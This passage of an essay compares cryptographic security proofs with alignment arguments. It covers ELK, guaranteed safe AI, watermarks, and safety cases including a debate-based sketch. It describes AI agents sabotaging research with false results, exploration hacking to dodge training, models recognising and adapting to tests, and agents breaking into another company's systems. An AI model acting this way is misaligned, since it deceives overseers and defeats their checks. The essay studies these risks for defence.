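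The builder might train the model to answer questions about cases where people know the right answer. The breaker replies that two very different models would do equally well in this training. One reports the information it has, and the other predicts what a person looking at the picture would say. When people can't see the tampering, only the first gives the right answer, and nothing in the training favours it. The builder then has to change the strategy, and the breaker looks for a new counterexample.

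Bryant's play about Kerberos worked much like this, with a similar goal. ARC says in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that it has a counterexample to every strategy so far and hopes to find a strategy for which it can't think of one. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but most of the proposals explored approaches it had already considered.

The breaker has an easier task than someone attacking a real system, because it only has to describe the bad model consistently, not build it. Shoup similarly refuted the general claim about OAEP with a function that nobody knows how to construct in practice. A strategy that survives the breaker has therefore passed a stricter test than one that has only resisted real attacks, but it hasn't been proven to work. The method also provides no quantitative bound, and it isn't based on a stated assumption that a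 failure would refute. The goal is informal too, because nobody has defined what it means for a model to know something.

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* describes a game that starts with informal plans and objections and ends with formal ones. In cryptography, the 1982 definition of private encryption made a similar move from informal to formal arguments possible.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, proposes proofs about an AI system's effects on the world. The proposal has three components: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof or numerical bound showing that the system meets the specification in the world model.

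The world model and the specification together play the role of a security game. If a system with a valid proof still violates its specification, the world model must have been wrong, so every violation refutes an assumption. Anyone can also attack that assumption by comparing the model with the world. But each system and setting needs a new assumption, so it can't build up the decades of failed attacks that support DDH.

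Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately. They argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world and it is better to state them, and that if AI systems can plan well enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. The last reply is weaker, because people may not be able to inspect a model that a machine can use to plan. They accept that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility in modelling human behaviour. They suggest letting the model allow a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving safety for all of them, much as a reduction covers every adversary.

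Theorem-style arguments can also show how errors in the model weaken a safety guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million, this bound falls to about 37% after a million decisions, which takes about twelve days at one decision per second. The bound can be proved, but the value of ε has to come from evidence about the world.

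The specification is difficult for a different reason. Engineers already write specifications for collision avoidance and medical devices, but a chatbot that must never give harmful advice needs a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues note that almost any fact about the world can make advice harmful, and that people disagree about borderline cases. Requiring that the system never give advice it believes to be harmful doesn't avoid the problem, because someone then has to extract its beliefs, as ARC is trying to do. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from none to a complete encoding of everything people might want. A proof can be correct and still not prevent a harm that the specification omits, as with the length field in SSH.

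"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" acknowledges that its verifier would be difficult to build, because formal proofs are hard to produce even for fairly simple programs and AI systems add difficulties of their own. The paper expresses hope that progress in automated theorem proving will help. It also allows for weaker guarantees, including ones that hold only in the limit of unlimited data or computation. Cryptographers had the same problem with theorems for "large enough keys", which did not establish whether a particular key size was secure. The paper proposes a research programme and contains no proof for a referee to check.

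### Undetectable watermarks

A result about AI can meet the cryptographic standard. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text that someone with a secret key can recognise later. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) requires that nobody without the key can tell watermarked output from the model's ordinary output. In the corresponding game, a distinguisher sends prompts of its choice to an oracle, which is either the original model or the watermarked one, and has to tell which.

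A simplified scheme, in which the model writes one bit at a time, shows how a proof can work. To write a 1 with probability p, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and writes 1 if u is at most p.

1. The program writes the opening r of each response in the ordinary way, until the probability of the text so far has fallen to 2⁻ⁿ or less.
2. For the i-th bit after the opening, it uses F_K(r, i) as u, where F is a pseudorandom function with secret key K.
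3. Anyone with K can recompute these numbers and check whether 1s tend to appear where u is small.

A response that never becomes unpredictable enough, such as a sentence that the user asked the model to repeat, gets no watermark.

The proof uses the same two hops as the encryption proof, with the opening of each response in place of the random string. For q responses and a reduction D′ against F,

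Adv(D) ≤ Adv_F(D′) + q(q − 1)/2ⁿ⁺¹.

For a billion responses and n = 100, the second term is about one in two trillion. Christ and colleagues assume only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. Cryptographers can build pseudorandom functions from any one-way function, and much of the field already depends on this assumption.

Alignment lacks several things that made this proof possible. The proof uses the original model as the standard of comparison, so nobody has to define good output. The reduction runs the model as a subroutine without looking inside it, so the theorem needs no claims about neural networks or training. Only the random numbers change, the designer controls them, and the adversary is an outsider without the key.

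The difficulties return when the goal involves meaning. An attacker might remove a watermark by rewriting the text, but to say that the removal succeeded, we have to judge whether the new text is as good as the old. Boaz Barak, a cryptographer who also works on AI safety, and his co-authors showed in "Watermarks in the Sand" that removal is always possible under certain conditions, mainly that the attacker can judge quality and can make small changes that usually preserve it. Vaikuntanathan's slides for a talk, *Cryptography and AI*, still list the existence of unremovable watermarks as an open problem.

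### Cryptographers on transferring the format

Shafi Goldwasser, co-author of the 1982 paper, has described the method of definition, scheme and proof as a recipe, including in a talk that OpenAI hosted. In their MIT course *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) propose using this recipe for questions of trust in AI. They value reductions because both outcomes are useful. Either the scheme is secure or someone has learned to solve a hard problem.

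They also value proofs that a goal is impossible, because researchers then know to weaken the definition, limit the adversary or look for new assumptions. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a list of research topics, also includes protocols that work and fundamental barriers.

Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan both expect the transfer from cryptography to alignment to require new ideas. Vaikuntanathan describes cryptography as "theory first", adversarial and maximalistic, and machine learning as empirical, optimistic and pragmatic. After listing several attacks on AI models' safeguards, he adds that "we still do not have definition(s) of alignment!" He and Goldwasser also point out that nobody knows how to formalise "doing what humans want" in a way that stays valid when a system optimises for it and as systems become more capable.

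They also point out that in cryptography, the honest party runs a known algorithm, so a verifier can check that it did. In machine learning, by contrast, a verifier could confirm that a developer ran a stated training procedure on stated data and still not know whether the resulting model is accurate or aligned.

Much alignment research therefore relies on measurement. Anthropic recently tested whether AI agents could reduce deception and similar failures in other models, and chose these failures partly because they have public benchmarks. It contrasted them with scalable oversight and latent knowledge, where success is hard to measure. The theorems about debate concern scalable oversight and ARC's counterexamples concern latent knowledge, so a referee has no settled definition or accepted benchmark for either problem.

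One approach avoids defining alignment as a whole. Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum train models to give each answer with a proof that a fixed verifier can check. Training affects how often the model produces an acceptable proof, but the verifier rejects wrong answers with high probability on every input, however the model was trained. This requires a verifier that can recognise a correct answer. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan ask what "correct" and "proof" would mean for one particular patient's diagnosis.

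## Safety cases as a standard of argument for AI systems

Dalrymple and colleagues want referees to have a proof to check, but nobody has yet produced one for an AI system that acts freely in the world. Engineers who build aircraft or run nuclear plants can't prove that the whole system is safe either. Many of them instead write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

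### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety cases often use a notation called "claims, arguments, evidence". A case in this notation starts with one claim about the whole system and breaks it into smaller claims until each can be supported directly with evidence, such as test results, a calculation, a proof or a survey of experts. Each step includes an argument for why the smaller claims, or the evidence, are enough. The case also lists defeaters, possible facts that would undermine it, and how each has been dealt with.

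Suppose a developer claims that an AI model can't carry out a cyberattack on a hospital. Nobody can test this on a real hospital, so the developer instead claims that the model fails at a set of simpler hacking tasks, and uses its scores as evidence. This substitution depends on a side-claim that anyone who can attack a hospital can also do these tasks. The argument also has possible defeaters, which are reasons it might fail. For example, the model may have failed the tasks on purpose, or users might give it better tools than the testers did.

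In the side-claim, the developer gives a specific reason why the test results should be reassuring, which critics can dispute. If the developer listed only the scores, readers would have to guess that reason and could not dispute it.

A security proof leaves less to judgement than a safety case. Once a referee accepts the definitions and the hardness assumption, the conclusion follows by logic, whereas someone has to judge whether each side-claim in a safety case is plausible. But a safety case is about a real system in a real setting. Lindell's proof was about a model of Bluetooth pairing, and the devices turned out not to match it. A safety case for the devices would have needed an explicit claim, backed by evidence, that they matched the model, and could have used his proof to support another part of the argument.

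### The Nimrod safety case

Regulators of dangerous industries used to rely on rules that developers had to follow. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) recounts how a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that rules did not encourage developers to assess their systems' safety comprehensively. Safety cases emerged as an alternative and spread to defence, aerospace, software and autonomous vehicles. Organisations use them for major decisions, such as whether to build, buy or license a system.

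The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The safety case took nearly four years, from 2001 to 2005, and cost more than £400,000. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the third. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died.

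The government commissioned a lawyer, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. The aircraft had had serious design flaws for years, and the fire risk came from a hot-air duct and a modification for in-flight refuelling. According to Parallel Project Training's summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a competent safety case would have identified these risks and prevented the loss.

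*Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes Haddon-Cave putting much of the blame on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Those 30 years of flights are the same kind of evidence as many failed attacks on a cipher. People who already believe a conclusion have little reason to look for evidence against it, and neither the safety-case format nor an independent adviser corrected this.

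The review made 90 recommendations. According to *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, by the consultancy Risktec, the review mainly criticised a culture of "paper safety" and proposed "Risk Cases", which should be short, easy to understand and written by the organisation itself.

### Proposals for AI

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, proposed that AI developers justify training and deployment decisions in this way. They distinguish four kinds of argument:

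- inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried
- control: measures around the system are strong enough to prevent one
- trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe but will not
- deference: credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe

Inability arguments, which claim that a system can't cause serious harm, are the easiest to support with tests, but they stop working as systems become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has helped write templates and sketches of safety cases, including a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills and a sketch of a control argument. Google DeepMind has committed to producing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to producing similar documents.

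### A safety case based on debate

Trustworthiness is the category closest to alignment. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, most of them from AISI, wrote the first detailed sketch of a safety case of this kind in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). The case is hypothetical, and they use it to find out what evidence a developer would need.

An AI company has an agent that does AI research in an offline data centre. Developers send it a question, and it works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, on a task that would take people one or two weeks. It returns a paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. A second copy of the model, which only answers developers' questions, needs a separate safety argument.

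The developer trains the agent with prover–estimator debate and keeps training it during use. The safety case has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither can noticeably improve its payoff by changing its policy.
2. Near an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Its error rate does not rise past a stated limit ε during use.
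4. An agent with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

For claim 2, Buhl and colleagues compare the agent's answers with those of a hypothetical computation, M. They can't compare them with the truth, because debate is meant for questions that people can't answer. M would write out every argument and counterargument and have a simulated human judge decide every branch, which would take far too much computation to do in practice. The case therefore needs a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and separate reasons to believe that M's answers are true.

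The table marks how well each premise is supported. Nobody has yet tested any of the premises for a real system, so a premise counts as measurable if a developer could test it.

| Premise | Support offered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters of limited size can play near equilibrium | Theorem | Proved, under conditions |
| Training has stopped improving the debaters | Diminishing returns, reasonable outputs | Measurable |
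| Training can find the equilibrium in a realistic time | Results for much simpler games | Assumed |
| Exploration hacking is the main obstacle to finding it | "Mostly a hunch" | Assumed |
| The agent is not exploration hacking | Research ideas | Assumed |
| Debate gives nearly the same answers as M | Theorem | Proved, under conditions |
| Small errors don't change M's answers (stability) | None | Assumed |
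| Trees of arguments lead to the truth | Theoretical arguments | Assumed |
| Human judges make few systematic errors | Trial debates, some with known answers | Partly measurable |
| The simulated judge imitates people faithfully | Tests of its ability to deceive | Partly measurable |
| Continued training keeps the error rate low | Checks that it is set up correctly | Partly measurable |
| Sabotage takes at least Z bad actions | Threat modelling | Expert judgement |
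| The agent can't take Z bad actions in one run | Calculation | Follows if the error rate and Z are right |

In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying certain high-reward strategies so that training does not reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it does not want people to know about. Training would then stop improving the debater even though a better strategy existed. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect this but say they don't know how to get robust guarantees.

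The two theorems, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, were still forthcoming when Buhl and colleagues wrote. The theorems make other premises harder to satisfy. In the earlier example with ten levels of debate, each debater had to be within about five millionths of its best payoff, and a training curve that looks flat can't show that.

Buhl and colleagues also point out ways M itself might be wrong. A dishonest debater could define a term one way in one subclaim and another way in the next. If judges see only the last step of each branch, every branch looks valid even though the conclusion is false. Some true claims may also have no step-by-step argument, because researchers know them only from experience with many examples.

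### From an error rate to a safety claim

The last two rows of the table connect the error rate to the danger. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and up to 5% of its answers are wrong, the rate in that example, it can take up to 50 bad actions per run. Z therefore has to be more than 50, even if the agent chooses the worst possible moments for those actions.

The argument also depends on what the 5% is averaged over. In 100 such runs, the agent takes 100,000 actions and may get 5,000 of them wrong. It could have the same average by getting every action wrong in five runs and none wrong in the other 95. Buhl and colleagues rely on continued training to keep the error rate steady, but training corrects only the mistakes that the judging process catches, and they conservatively assume that a scheming agent makes mistakes the process can't catch.

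They also give a continuous version. Let ρ be the most damage that one decision can do, k the number of decisions between training updates, T the total number of decisions, and ε′ the error rate at the end of training. The total damage, compared with an aligned system, is then at most of the order of

ρk√T + ρε′T.

With k = 10, ε′ = 5% and a million decisions, and ignoring constant factors, the first term is 10,000ρ and the second is 50,000ρ. A perfect training signal would leave only the first term. The second grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so the safety case is convincing only if the worst single decision does very little damage. This may be true of an agent in an offline data centre, but Buhl and colleagues expect it not to hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

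Before anyone uses the agent's paper, a "checker" version of the model must debate it several times and approve it every time. If each debate had an independent 5% chance of passing a false paper, the paper would pass three debates only once in 8,000 attempts. But if the human judges share a blind spot, they will miss the same error in all three debates.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". If the agent sabotages research, at least one premise must be false, but unlike a reduction, the case does not show which one. The developer would have a dozen premises to investigate, and some, such as the claim that trees of arguments lead to the truth, are too imprecise to refute in advance.

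### Developers' reports and their reviewers

Companies have begun to publish arguments of this general kind. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of autonomous misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Two other Anthropic researchers reviewed the report, as did METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which drew on redacted and unredacted drafts and other material that Anthropic shared, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

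METR reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses, among other things, whether the report's information is adequate and its analysis rigorous. METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would help in some places. It expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the revised draft METR had seen.

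In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report about the danger of AI automating AI research, and raised two objections of the kind a referee would raise (METR 2026). The first was to the use of a survey as evidence, because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The second was that the overall argument missed a case, since AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

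Anthropic's August 2026 report had no such review at first. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have requested one but had not, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

METR has also written its own assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examines the risks from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A reviewer who sees only the developer's argument can miss a danger that the developer never considered, as happened with the Nimrod. An independent assessment can find dangers that are missing from the developer's argument.

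### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it will be difficult to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

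According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone on another team looks for holes in the safety case, independently estimates the risk, and writes a "dissent report". The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If someone finds a problem that may invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company must activate a plan for pausing every affected run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

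By 18 November, OpenAI had said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage. It also said it had held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own standards.

### Embedded assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to its systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four of them on 16 November. Apollo Research would investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' intentions and whether monitors would detect such attempts. METR would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce would examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and see some of its safety case documentation, and Goodfire would analyse the inner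 workings of models during training.

The terms are narrower than Altman promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Under the conditions Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say how the redactions affect its report. Mowshowitz objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

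Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list.

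Reviewers also have little time, like referees of cryptography papers. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit spent six days in total at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they said the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

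| Document or assessment | Reviewer | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage reports, 2025 and 2026 | METR, and Anthropic staff for the pilot | Publish a review |
| Anthropic's Risk Report, February 2026 | METR, for one section | Publish a review |
| OpenAI's safety cases for training | A dissenting colleague, then senior leaders | Leaders can each veto the run |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Four outside organisations | Publish findings, subject to redactions |

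There seems to be no public record of an outside review making a company withdraw a safety argument or a model. The closest thing to a rejection is OpenAI's own decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports concerned models already in use. Crypto 2025, by contrast, rejected about three quarters of its submissions, and a program committee can reject a paper without its authors' agreement.

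### Attacks designed for the defence

Referees of research on defending image classifiers enforce a demanding standard without proofs. An attacker can make a classifier misread a picture by changing the pixels very slightly, and researchers have proposed many defences. For years they tested these mainly with existing attacks. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted, and found that seven relied on an effect that only made attacks harder to compute. They broke six of these completely and one partly.

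The usual attacks calculate in which direction to slightly change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. A defence can disrupt this by rounding every pixel to the nearest tenth. Pixels of 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so such a tiny change has no effect and the attack cannot find a direction. This makes the defence look strong, but an attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when choosing a direction and then move the pixel to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6.

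*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) recommends that authors state what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and then try to break their own defence with attacks designed specifically for it, called adaptive attacks. It also recommends sanity checks. For example, an attacker who may change every pixel without limit should always succeed, since they could replace the whole picture. If a paper reports that its defence still works in that case, the attack used in the evaluation must be faulty. A referee can see this in the paper's own graph without having to break the defence.

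Like the cryptographic standard, this one requires a definition of the attacker and of success. But it does not require a reduction, so the evidence is still that certain people tried and failed to break the defence. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and others broke thirteen published defences whose developers had attempted adaptive tests. In 2025 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke twelve defences meant to protect language models from malicious instructions, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

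Applying the norm to safety cases requires one change, because a language model, unlike an image classifier, may behave differently when tested. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests and adapt to them. An adaptive test of a safety case would assume that the model knows the developer's tests and monitors and is trying to pass. Apollo's assessment comes close, since it includes strong attempts to provoke subversion and examines whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

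### Arguments over a common format

Alignment research produces theorems, experiments and expert judgements, and a safety case can combine them. The debate theorems became two rows in a table of thirteen premises, so readers can see how much the theorems leave unsupported. Safety cases also suit decisions about particular systems, which companies have to make with or without a theorem. They give researchers a list of problems to work on, too. Buhl and colleagues say that ideas from writing their sketch became the basis for the alignment part of AISI's research agenda.

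Critics object that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this argument in 2011 and cited confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. She suggested that safety analysts try to show that the system is unsafe instead. The Nimrod case is evidence for her argument. Defeaters and dissent reports are meant to counter this bias, but in OpenAI's process the dissenter works for the same company and the case goes to its own leaders. Shoup found the gap in OAEP because the proof was public and breaking it would earn him credit. OpenAI promises in its guidelines to give a board committee and auditors access to safety cases, but they are a much smaller group of potential critics than the readers of a published proof.

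No one knows how to calculate the confidence that a safety case deserves. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of ten premises, the chance that all ten are true could be as low as 50%, and is about 60% if they are independent. A game-hopping proof adds up losses in a similar way, but those losses come from formulas, whereas the 95% is an opinion. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and showed that they can give implausible results. Buhl and colleagues would prefer to state claims as probabilities in a real safety case, but they offer no method for choosing the numbers. A reviewer can identify the weakest premise without an overall number, and METR's objections to Anthropic's survey were arguably useful without one. But without a threshold, two reviewers can agree on every weakness and disagree on whether the model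 is safe enough.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the assurance specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that alignment researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but not the practice. Engineers in established industries use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment researchers have mostly used it to justify a finished system at deployment. OpenAI's requirement for a case before and during training, with a plan for pausing if the case fails, answers part of this criticism, although OpenAI treats a full safety case as a goal it has not reached.

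Finally, developers do not share definitions. Anthropic's "very low, but not fully negligible" has no agreed meaning that other companies must use, and OpenAI's safety cases may define misaligned behaviour differently. Defenders of the format can reply that cryptographers took years to settle on what IND-CCA meant, and that disagreements become visible only when people write their arguments down. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes a post in which OpenAI asks for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence".

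On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers show their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests. This could help companies agree on when a developer must provide new evidence, but they would still need to agree on how much is enough.
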